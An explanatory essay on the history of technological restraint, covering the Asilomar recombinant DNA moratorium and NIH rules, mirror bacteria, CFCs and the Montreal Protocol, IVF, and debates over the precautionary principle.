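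*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the alarm to a single experiment planned in 1971 by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford. Berg wanted to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and put the hybrid into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. A student in his laboratory described the plan at a workshop, and the microbiologist Robert Pollack telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped bacterium might carry tumour genes into people. Berg postponed that part of the work. Two years later other researchers had a much easier method, and somebody at a conference exclaimed that they could now combine any DNA. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and it put Berg in charge of a committee.

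Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins they did not already have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. The letter also urged scientists to think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria. Its 11 signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the new method for recombining DNA. They acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated and that the halt might prevent some worthwhile experiments. This was the early stage of the Collingridge dilemma, when a technology is easy to control but nobody can prove that control is needed.

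The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium the first in the history of science and reports that scientists universally observed it. Open laboratories may all have done so, but in the early 1970s the secret Soviet biological weapons programme was taking up genetic engineering, partly to make germs that resist antibiotics, which scientists following the letter would not have attempted. Five Soviet scientists attended the conference that ended the moratorium, including two from a Moscow institute whose director, Yuri Ovchinnikov, had helped persuade the Soviet leadership to use genetic engineering for weapons.

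### Asilomar

The conference took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. Berg chose the final list of about 150 scientists, 90 of them American. Sixteen journalists also came, after agreeing to publish nothing until the conference ended.

The main principle of *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) was that an experiment's containment should match its estimated risk as closely as possible. The statement sorted experiments into four levels.

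| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; most DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes droplets, no sucking up liquids by mouth |
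| Moderate | Random pieces of DNA from mammals or birds; most work with animal viruses | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Organisms that could do severe harm to people or the environment | Air locks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested weak bacteria |

Mammal DNA was rated riskier than frog DNA because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that can infect people. The ban on mouth pipetting changed how researchers worked. Fredrickson recalls that they had been sucking virus cultures into glass tubes with only a cotton plug between the liquid and their lips.

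The scientists deferred only three kinds of experiment: copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. Everything else could go ahead at some level of containment. Berg and colleagues called the levels interim assignments, to be raised or lowered with later experience. Such a system can work despite a wrong guess, because the guess can be corrected by moving that kind of experiment to another level.

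The most useful new idea was biological containment, which the British molecular biologist Sydney Brenner promoted energetically at the meeting. Scientists can weaken bacteria so that they die if they escape, in addition to keeping them in with walls and air locks. Some researchers stayed up late one night and by morning had a design for a safer virus to carry genes.

On the last evening, a panel of lawyers described the damages that scientists might have to pay if somebody fell ill. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and by noon most participants had voted for it by show of hands, with four or five against. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, voted against the statement. Earlier in the week he had called for an end to the moratorium.

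### The rules of 1976

The NIH (1976), the American government's medical research agency, replaced the Asilomar recommendations with stricter guidelines on 23 June 1976. *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) describes their two scales of containment, physical and biological. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, an isolated laboratory where scientists worked through gloves fixed to airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* called K-12, to EK3, a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals. Each permitted experiment needed a certain level on both scales, so that one barrier would help if the other failed.

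An EK2 strain had to be so weak that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million would keep the foreign gene alive outside special laboratory conditions. If somebody accidentally swallowed 1,000 such bacteria, the chance that any would survive was at most about 1 in 100,000. But a 10-litre tank of dense culture contains about 10¹³ bacteria, so a complete spill would leave roughly 100,000 survivors, which is why the rules limited volume as well as type of experiment.

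The guidelines deferred six classes of work, adding the deliberate release of recombinant organisms into the environment and some experiments with plant diseases. They bound only federally funded laboratories, though many companies chose to comply.

The rules slowed some routes to genetically engineered insulin more than others, but they didn't stop the technology. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work. In 1978 the Harvard biologist Walter Gilbert took his team to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to look for the human insulin gene, because the experiment required P4 containment. Their material became contaminated, and they copied rat insulin genes instead. Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded, avoided most of the restrictions by building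 its insulin gene chemically. Diabetics could buy the resulting insulin from 1982.

### Why the rules were relaxed

Within a year, experts on infection had undermined the main fear. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, they agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. A bacterium needs many traits working together to cause an epidemic, and decades in laboratories had left K-12 badly suited to the human gut.

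Some of this evidence had been available at Asilomar. Two British scientists presented experiments there suggesting that K-12 rarely passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. One of them, Ephraim Anderson, asked the panel that had proposed the strictest rules how many of its members had handled germs that cause epidemics. The panel members admitted that they had too little experience. Fredrickson, the NIH director who issued the guidelines, later conceded in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the molecular biologists should have consulted more experts on infection.

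Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin at the NIH ran the most direct test. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily, into weakened *E. coli* in a P4 laboratory. This was the second type of experiment that the 1974 letter had asked scientists to postpone. Mice that ate the living bacteria did not become infected. Injecting some forms of the recombinant DNA did infect mice, as critics pointed out, but far less readily than the virus itself.

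A lawsuit almost stopped this test. Opponents of the research sued in May 1977, and a court refused them an injunction only in March 1978. Their position was understandable if they thought the experiment itself was dangerous, but winning would have kept a fear alive by preventing anyone from checking whether it was justified. Fredrickson (1991) describes a similar problem at Asilomar, where scientists wanted to forbid the experiments that would eventually answer their questions.

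The NIH was slow to use what it learned. Fredrickson writes that the guidelines needed revision within six months, but he had not included a procedure for revising them, and they hardly changed for two and a half years. New rules took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment required for others and made further changes easier. The NIH then amended the rules about every three months. By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant DNA clones without demonstrating any actual hazard.

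The scientists of 1974 had therefore overestimated the danger of most of the work. That does not make the halt a mistake, since it lasted only about seven months and nobody could have known in advance how reassuring the answer would be. The evidence also concerned K-12 much more than genetic engineering in general. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that adding one mouse gene to mousepox had unexpectedly produced a virus that killed even many vaccinated mice. Putting genes into a feeble laboratory bacterium turned out to be safe, but the original rules rightly treated dangerous germs differently.

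### Cambridge sets up its own board

On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a public hearing on whether to allow recombinant DNA research. Harvard was planning a laboratory for the work, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci strongly opposed it. Two weeks later the council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and set up a board of residents to advise it. The council later extended the moratorium.

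The board's members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer, a doctor and a former mayor who sold heating oil. Talbot reports that none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. They heard more than 75 hours of testimony and recommended in January 1977 that the research continue, essentially under the NIH rules with some extra safeguards. Vellucci wanted to extend the ban for another 90 days, but Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that the council agreed to only 30.

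The council adopted the board's recommendations in February. The Crimson's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that the city capped experiments at P3 with EK2 bacteria, so work that needed P4 could not take place in Cambridge. A new five-member committee would oversee all the research in the city.

Many scientists had feared that the public would panic. The board is good evidence that ordinary people can reach a sensible decision on a technical subject if they have enough time and hear from both sides. It may also have helped the industry, because companies knew what the city would permit. Biogen, one of the first biotechnology companies, moved to Cambridge in 1982, and the city is now one of the industry's main centres. But the board only had to adjust the experts' rules, which was much easier than writing rules from nothing. And if one council member had voted differently, there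 might have been no moratorium and no board.

### What Asilomar left out

Before Asilomar ended, Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, argued in an open letter that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own. The group wanted the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

The scientists deciding how much risk to accept also stood to benefit from the research. Most wanted discoveries and careers more than money, but Stanford soon had a financial interest too, and applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method in November 1974, during the moratorium. People who lived near the laboratories would share the danger but not these rewards. Outsiders therefore had a good reason to ask for a say, even though the scientists erred towards caution. The same issue returned in the AI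 disputes of 2026.

The agenda was narrow as well. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told participants at the start that they would set aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes, and concentrate on laboratory safety. That probably made agreement possible, since the scientists barely agreed on laboratory safety in three and a half days. But laboratory containment does not protect against people who want to release a germ, and the Soviet biological weapons programme was already under way. The ethics of altering human genes was also left for later. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, scientists were still arguing about whether to call for a moratorium on such births.

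Some of this changed in February 2025, when about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary conference, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The organisers invited ethicists, historians and security specialists as well as biologists, and put biological weapons on the programme. The participants wrote a series of appeals that people could sign individually, instead of one statement for everybody to approve. One of the points on which they agreed most widely concerned mirror bacteria, which nobody had considered in 1975.

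### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things have a handedness. A molecule and its mirror image contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but they fit other molecules differently, much as a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be built from the mirror images of these molecules.

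Chemists already make individual mirror molecules, and some are useful. The body's enzymes have trouble breaking them down, so a mirror-image drug may last longer. A living mirror cell would be much harder to make and would probably take at least a decade.

In December 2024 Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues published "Confronting risks of mirror life" in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless compelling new evidence shows that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had worked towards a mirror cell herself but gave up that goal. Her co-authors included immunologists, ecologists and experts on plant disease, the kinds of specialists who were missing from Asilomar.

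Much of the immune system recognises germs by the shape of their molecules and then cuts up their proteins to prepare a stronger response. Receptors and enzymes that fit ordinary molecules would often fail to fit mirror ones. In 1993 American researchers injected mice with a small bacterial protein and with its mirror image, and only the natural version provoked antibodies. A person infected with mirror bacteria might therefore be like somebody with a severe immune deficiency, in whom even normally harmless bacteria can be fatal. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought the same problem could affect many animals and plants.

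Outdoors, food shortages and natural enemies, mainly viruses and microscopic predators, limit the growth of ordinary bacterial populations. Viruses that infect bacteria could not reproduce in a mirror cell, and many predators could not digest one. Mirror bacteria could not use much of the food around them, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* can live on them.

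A slow-growing organism can still spread if hardly anything kills it. If mirror bacteria doubled only once every ten days and none died, one cell would become about 100 billion in a year (2^36.5). But if starvation killed more than half of them every ten days, they would die out. The danger depends heavily on how quickly they would die, which nobody has measured.

The scientists feared that if mirror bacteria could infect many species and persist in soil and water, they might cause deadly infections on an unprecedented scale. Doctors might develop antibiotics for people, but could not treat every forest and wild animal. The scientists also distrusted built-in safeguards, such as making the bacteria depend on an artificial nutrient, because these might fail or somebody might deliberately remove them.

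Each step is uncertain. If mirror bacteria had independent 50 per cent chances of surviving outdoors, overcoming immune defences and spreading widely, the chance of all three would be 12.5 per cent, which is far too high for a possible global catastrophe. The steps are probably not independent, because all three depend on how much handedness matters to other organisms.

### Where to draw the line

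"Confronting risks of mirror life" calls for an end to research that aims to create mirror organisms and asks funders not to support it. It does not call for restrictions on mirror-image proteins, DNA or drugs, because these molecules can't reproduce as bacteria can. This distinction resembles the guideline Kurzweil endorsed against machines that can replicate in nature.

At a conference in Manchester in September 2025, researchers disagreed about the mirror ribosome. The ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, and a mirror version could make mirror-image drugs more cheaply. It would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Stopping before building one gives a wider safety margin but loses more of the useful chemistry.

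Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, argues that a mirror organism remains far out of reach and that people should not confuse it with mirror molecules. The American biochemist Andrew Ellington more bluntly compared a ban to outlawing the transistor because of worries about cybercrime 30 years later. His comparison would be apt if the proposal had been to end mirror chemistry. It works less well against a proposal not to create mirror bacteria, because the transistor had enormous uses, whereas hardly anyone needs a complete mirror bacterium.

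Others doubt the biological argument that mirror bacteria would be so dangerous. Some defences, such as the bleach-like chemicals that white blood cells produce, work regardless of molecular handedness. Mirror bacteria would also find few suitable nutrients in a new environment and face billions of established competitors. The scientists who raised the alarm discussed these points and claimed only that nobody could rule out a disaster. That is easier to defend than a prediction of disaster, but the same reasoning would justify a great many bans if the possible benefits were ignored.

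So far, official and scientific bodies have mostly issued recommendations. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed mirror life among the dangers behind its new Doomsday Clock setting, and complained that the international community still had no plan for dealing with it. The Biological Weapons Convention applies to biological agents whatever their origin, so it would cover a mirror germ made as a weapon, but it does not stop a university from making one for peaceful research.

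### Testing the fear without building the organism

The rules for recombinant DNA allowed most of the research to continue, so scientists kept learning how dangerous it was. A ban on building mirror bacteria removes the most direct test of whether they are dangerous. If the fear is mistaken, researchers might obey the ban for decades without finding out.

A direct test would be hard to justify, though. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that mirror bacteria could kill everyone, and a 0.1 per cent chance that they would escape during testing. The expected number of deaths would be 800,000 (0.1 × 0.001 × 8 billion). These figures are invented, but even if the true risk were a thousand times smaller, the expected loss would be 800 lives for an experiment with few practical benefits. Rowe and Martin could run their test because a leak of weakened *E. coli* would at worst have been a much smaller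 disaster.

Scientists can still learn a lot about mirror bacteria indirectly, because mirror-image molecules interact with each other almost exactly as the originals do. To find out whether a natural immune molecule would attack a mirror bacterium, they can make the mirror image of that molecule and test it on an ordinary bacterium. The result should be the same, and the experiment creates nothing that can reproduce. In 1990, before anyone was worried about mirror life, researchers made mirror versions of several small proteins that kill bacteria by punching holes in their membranes, and found that they worked about as well as the natural ones. This is mild evidence that the natural versions would kill mirror bacteria too.

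Such tests can check only one part of the immune system at a time. Nobody can build a mirror mouse to see how the parts work together, let alone a mirror forest to see how an ecosystem would respond. The tests can more easily show that one defence works than that all the defences together would be enough. The evidence that ended the fear of K-12 came partly from decades of handling the bacterium, and mirror bacteria have no such record.

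An unnecessary ban on mirror bacteria would probably do less harm than one on recombinant DNA would have done. A permanent ban in 1975 would have prevented or delayed genetically engineered insulin, several vaccines and much of what biologists now know about genes. Most of the known medical uses of mirror biology need only molecules, which the proposed ban leaves alone. The restraint is also easier to keep because few people have much to gain by breaking it. If somebody finds a valuable use for a whole mirror cell, the ban will mean giving up more, and there will still be no safe way to test the organism directly.

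## CFCs and in vitro fertilisation: two early judgments that were reversed

It may take decades to learn whether scientists are right about mirror bacteria. Two older technologies have been around long enough for us to check the first judgments of them, and in both cases those judgments were close to the opposite of today's. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases made of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, were introduced as a safe replacement for poisonous gases, but governments later banned them. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise a human egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, is now routine medicine, but several leading ethicists of the early 1970s thought it was plainly wrong.

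### The safe refrigerant

Refrigerators in the 1920s used toxic gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride. Late in the decade, methyl chloride leaking from household refrigerators killed several people in Chicago. In 1928 Thomas Midgley and his colleagues, working for General Motors, found that a CFC cooled just as well and was neither flammable nor toxic. Midgley demonstrated both properties to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by inhaling a lungful of the gas and blowing out a candle with it.

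Manufacturers later put CFCs into foam, air conditioners and above all spray cans, and by 1974 they were making about 800,000 tonnes a year of the two main types. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, wondered where it all went. In a paper in *Nature* that June, they argued that nothing in the lower atmosphere destroys CFCs, so the gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees the chlorine. A chlorine atom (Cl) then takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), and gives it up again when it meets a loose one:

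Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out unchanged, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that damages DNA and causes skin cancer.

An ethics board in 1930 would have asked whether the new gas was poisonous, explosive or corrosive, and the correct answer each time was no. It could hardly have asked about ozone, because Sydney Chapman published the first good theory of how the ozone layer forms only that year, and chemists didn't work out how traces of other gases could destroy it until around 1970. The instrument that first detected CFCs in ordinary air dates from 1957. The board would also have been judging a coolant sealed inside machines, with no reason to imagine billions of spray cans. The gas did its damage because it was so stable, so stricter tests of the kind available in 1930 would only have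 made it look better.

The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in the 1920s that leaded petrol, Midgley's other famous product, would slowly poison the public, so a review of that technology would only have had to heed his warning. CFCs, by contrast, posed both parts of the Collingridge dilemma, because their harm was hard to predict early on and they were hard to control once they were widely used.

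Someone might still have acted before 1974. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* dates the first clear warning about CFCs to that year, but says people may have missed earlier clues. If a rule had required anyone releasing a very long-lived gas to find out where it ends up, Rowland's question would have come up in the 1950s, and nobody would have had to guess the answer.

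### Acting before the proof

The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden banned most CFC sprays within about six years of the paper, while the evidence was still theoretical. Estimates of the eventual ozone loss kept changing. The American National Academy of Sciences put it at about 16 per cent in 1979 but at only 2 to 4 per cent by 1984, which would have reassured anyone who had waited for better science.

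In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over its Halley station was thinning sharply every spring. Scientists measure ozone in Dobson units; 100 units equal a layer of pure ozone one millimetre thick at ground level. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) shows that the lowest satellite reading over Antarctica fell from 194 units in 1979 to 124 in 1985. NASA's software had flagged very low readings as probable errors, and its staff were still checking them when the Survey published its findings. Atmospheric models had not predicted the thinning because they left out chemical reactions on the surface of icy clouds.

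Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while research aircraft were still collecting the measurements that tied the ozone hole to chlorine. The treaty's preamble accurately describes its controls as "precautionary measures".

### How the Montreal Protocol works

The treaty limits each country's production and consumption of listed chemicals, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Officials can therefore check most compliance from the records of a fairly small number of chemical plants and ports, without inspecting individual refrigerator owners. The first limits were modest, but members tightened them quickly.

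| Meeting | Limit on the main CFCs in rich countries |
|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half the 1986 level from 1998 |
| London, 1990 | None from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | None from 1996 |

Developing countries had until 2010 to phase out CFCs, and a fund paid for by richer members covers much of their cost of complying with the treaty. The Ozone Secretariat, which runs the treaty's meetings, reports that in November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new money.

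Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the schedule for a chemical already on the list, provided that majorities of both rich and developing countries agree. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it, though in practice members have always settled by consensus. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The Asilomar scientists had also expected to revise their rules as they learned more, but they had no treaty to amend.

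Some uses could continue after the deadline if they were necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society and had no feasible substitute. Members approved the amounts each year. The main exemption was for asthma inhalers, and it ended once manufacturers developed inhalers without CFCs.

The treaty also forbids members to trade in the listed chemicals with countries outside it. Without this rule, a country could have stayed out and captured the market that members were giving up. Every country eventually joined. The economist Scott Barrett gives the trade rule much of the credit for the treaty's success, because staying out became less attractive with each new member.

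It helped that substitutes existed and that the largest producer, DuPont, expected to sell them. But the substitutes had to be judged too. The first generation, HCFCs, still damaged ozone a little, so members scheduled a phase-out for them as well. The next, HFCs, don't damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, and members are now reducing them under an amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016. Chemists had good grounds for calling each replacement safer than the last, and they were right each time about the known danger.

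### How scientists caught the cheats

By 2010 reported production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, was close to zero. Old foam still leaked the gas, but in dwindling amounts. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 52 years on average, so without new emissions roughly 2 per cent would disappear every year. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American agency NOAA and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed from about 0.8 to 0.4 per cent a year. After allowing for changes in air circulation, they concluded that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, since 2012. The extra gas was more concentrated in the northern hemisphere and almost certainly came from new production.

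The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached foam makers in China, and staff at 18 companies admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase to eastern China, mainly to two provinces. China cracked down, and global emissions fell back within about two years of the first report.

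This detection was impressive but depended partly on luck. The cheats happened to be upwind of two good monitoring stations, and large parts of the world have none nearby. Members discussed new stations at their meeting in November 2026, but according to the Ozone Secretariat they could not agree on how the host countries would run them. They also noted a continuing gap between reported emissions of one HFC and what instruments measure in the air.

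### Recovery

The secretariat says that countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, but the ozone layer is healing slowly because the gases already released last so long. CFC-12, the second main type, has an average lifetime of about 100 years, so even with no further emissions, half of the peak amount in the air would remain some 70 years later.

The size of the ozone hole also varies with the weather. The World Meteorological Organization's bulletin, WMO (2026), ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. A year later, NOAA (2026) announced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of records, averaging 9.6 million square miles, and attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of polar winds. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger at the chlorine levels of 2000. Neither year alone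 is strong evidence about the trend.

The 2022 scientific assessment, as summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. These dates may be too early, as The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade, but long-term recovery* (2026) gives the 2070s for the Antarctic hole. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

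One cause of delay is a gap in the treaty. Its limits exempt chemicals that factories use up as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the real figure at about 3.6 per cent and calculated that such leaks could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Montreal Protocol ran into trouble where its rules depended on what a technology was used for. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) names spacecraft debris as another possible cause of delay, one that nobody had in mind in 1987.

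Even so, the restraint was clearly right. In 2009 Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which CFC use had kept growing by 3 per cent a year. In that simulation, about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065.

### The case against IVF

In 1969 the Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards and his colleagues announced that they had fertilised human eggs in a dish. Edwards was working with the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe, and Jean Purdy ran much of the laboratory. They wanted to help women with blocked fallopian tubes.

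Leon Kass, an American doctor and biochemist, argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1971 that researchers should not attempt in vitro fertilisation (IVF), because nobody could find out whether it harmed children without creating some. He said those children could not consent to the risk and, unlike a sick child who needed an untested drug, did not stand to benefit from it. In the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1972, the theologian Paul Ramsey called IVF "unethical medical experimentation on possible future human beings" and argued for an absolute ban. An editorial in the same journal that year called for a moratorium.

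James Watson, who would later oppose restrictions on recombinant DNA, told Edwards at a meeting in Washington that he would have to accept infanticide, because there would be mistakes. Critics also expected IVF to lead to surrogate motherhood, embryo selection and eventually human cloning.

Edwards replied that damaged early embryos usually die before birth, and that rabbits and mice conceived by IVF had been normal. This evidence was useful but limited, and the critics reasonably asked for tests on monkeys first. Meeting that condition would have delayed human IVF by years, because the first rhesus monkey conceived by IVF was born in 1983, five years after the first human.

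No result could have satisfied the strictest form of Kass and Ramsey's argument. If people may not try a procedure until they know it is safe for children, and can learn this only by using it to have children, they may never try it. The same argument would have ruled out the first caesarean section. Ordinary conception also exposes a child to risks without its consent, and about 3 per cent of babies have a major birth defect. A more workable standard is that IVF should not be much riskier than ordinary conception, and Kass moved towards this view. By 1979 he no longer objected in principle to married couples using their own eggs and sperm, though he opposed federal funding and still worried about where the technique would lead.

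### The restraint that failed

Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Edwards and Steptoe's work on IVF in 1971, although nobody banned the procedure. Martin Johnson and colleagues, who studied the council's papers in 2010, found that its referees doubted that IVF was safe, considered limiting births more urgent than treating infertility, and disliked the pair's appearances in the press. An American heiress supplied much of the money instead.

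Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by IVF, was born healthy in Oldham on 25 July 1978. Her birth changed opinion more than the evidence justified. Even if IVF had seriously harmed half the children conceived by it, the first would have had an even chance of being healthy. Researchers would have needed about 750 IVF babies, and as many others for comparison, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that IVF had doubled the rate of major defects from 3 to 6 per cent. They did not have that many IVF babies until the mid-1980s.

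In the United States, federal rules required an ethics board to approve any government-funded research on IVF. The board gave cautious approval in 1979, then lapsed when the government stopped renewing it. No federal money followed for more than a decade. Private clinics went ahead anyway, so the restraint mainly meant that patients used a technology on which the government had funded little research. Britain instead set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock, then passed a law in 1990 that licensed clinics and forbade keeping embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days.

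An estimate published in 2025 put the number of children born through IVF and related methods at more than 13 million. The figure is rough because many countries keep poor records.

### Which objections the evidence could settle

| Objection | Could evidence settle it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Many of the children would have severe abnormalities | Yes | Defects are somewhat more common, but most of the children are healthy |
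| Parents and children would not bond normally | Yes | Studies of families have generally found good relationships |
| IVF would lead to surrogacy, embryo selection and embryo research | Yes | All three followed |
| It turns having a child into manufacture | Only in part | People still disagree |
| It is wrong to create embryos and discard them | No | People still disagree |

The medical prediction was wrong about the size of the danger. In a 2012 study of about 309,000 births in South Australia, Michael Davies and colleagues found birth defects in 8.3 per cent of children born after fertility treatment and 5.8 per cent of other children. The usual figure is 3 per cent, but the study counted more conditions as defects. Once the researchers adjusted for factors such as the mother's age, the difference largely disappeared for ordinary IVF but remained when doctors had injected a single sperm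 into the egg. The parents' infertility may explain some of the remaining difference.

Multiple births, which the critics had said little about, did much more harm. Clinics transferred several embryos at once to raise the odds of pregnancy, and by the late 1990s about half of American IVF babies were twins or triplets, who are often born too early. The critics also paid surprisingly little attention to the women. Of the 282 who took part in the Oldham work up to 1978, only two had a baby from it.

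The critics were right about where IVF would lead, except that nobody is known to have cloned a person. But their prediction of embryo selection is an objection to IVF only if embryo selection is bad. Parents who use it to avoid passing on a fatal disease would say it is not. People who object to choosing embryos for height or intelligence can reply that clinics that screen for disease can also try to select for those traits.

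The birth of healthy children through IVF does not refute the view that an embryo has a right to life. The Catholic Church still condemns IVF, partly because clinics discard embryos and partly because the procedure separates conception from sex. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful death law, and several clinics stopped treatment until legislators gave them legal protection. Experience therefore showed that IVF was fairly safe rather than that it was good, and most people then found that their other objections were not strong enough to deny couples a child.

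### How common is each mistake?

We can't tell from one example of each error which is more common. The best-known attempt to count false alarms is *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a 2013 chapter by Hansen and Tickner published by the European Environment Agency. It builds on *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health*, a journal article by Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), which tested the common claim that precaution produces a great many unnecessary rules.

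The researchers searched the literature for cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm, found 88, and checked each one. According to Irish Environment's summary, only four were in fact false alarms: the American response to swine flu, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, and the alarm over a maize disease called Southern corn leaf blight. In about 30 cases the risk was real. In the rest, either the science was unsettled or there was a problem with how people had defined the risk.

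Four out of 88 is under 5 per cent, and four out of the roughly 34 cases with a clear answer is about 12 per cent. Both figures show that critics of regulation had often chosen poor examples. Neither figure measures the share of precautionary rules that were mistaken, because the 88 cases are not a random sample of such rules. The result also depends on who classified the cases, and the publisher, the European Environment Agency, was not neutral. Its *More or less precaution?* attributes opposition to precaution to vested interests and to scientists too attached to conventional thinking.

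A more serious bias would remain even if the judges were perfectly fair, because a case can count as a false alarm only if somebody later gathers evidence that the danger was small. If governments had banned IVF worldwide in 1972, there would be no healthy children conceived by IVF to study. Cautious reviewers today would probably list IVF as a case where the science is unsettled, or not list it at all. Wrongly suppressed technologies are therefore harder to identify than wrongly permitted ones, whose harms tend to emerge eventually.

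Lists of missed harms have the opposite bias. The agency's two volumes on early warnings mostly contain hazards that their authors selected because the warnings proved right. The asbestos example is damning, since the first credible warning came in 1898 and Britain banned the material completely only in 1999. But a reader can't tell from that example how many other warnings made in 1898 proved wrong.

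Even a reliable count would not be enough to decide how cautious to be. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 new chemicals are seriously harmful, and that an early test flags 8 of those 10 along with 50 harmless ones. About 86 per cent of the flagged chemicals are then harmless. Banning everything flagged would still be worthwhile if missing a harmful chemical were more than about six times as bad as banning a harmless one (50 ÷ 8).

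### Precaution and its rivals

Under the precautionary principle, people should not wait for proof before preventing serious harm. The 1992 Rio Declaration contains a mild version, under which lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage may be serious or irreversible. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to introduce a technology to show that it is safe. Cambridge Network describes the principle as practically fundamental to the European Union, and reports critics' view that it kills off new technologies.

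The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the most influential objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He accepts the mild version of the precautionary principle but argues that the strong version gives no guidance, because every option carries risks. In 1976, for example, the American government feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused a few hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disease. The strong version would have forbidden both vaccinating and failing to vaccinate. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give an answer only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice vivid dangers more than dull ones, and fear losing what they have more than they regret missing a benefit.

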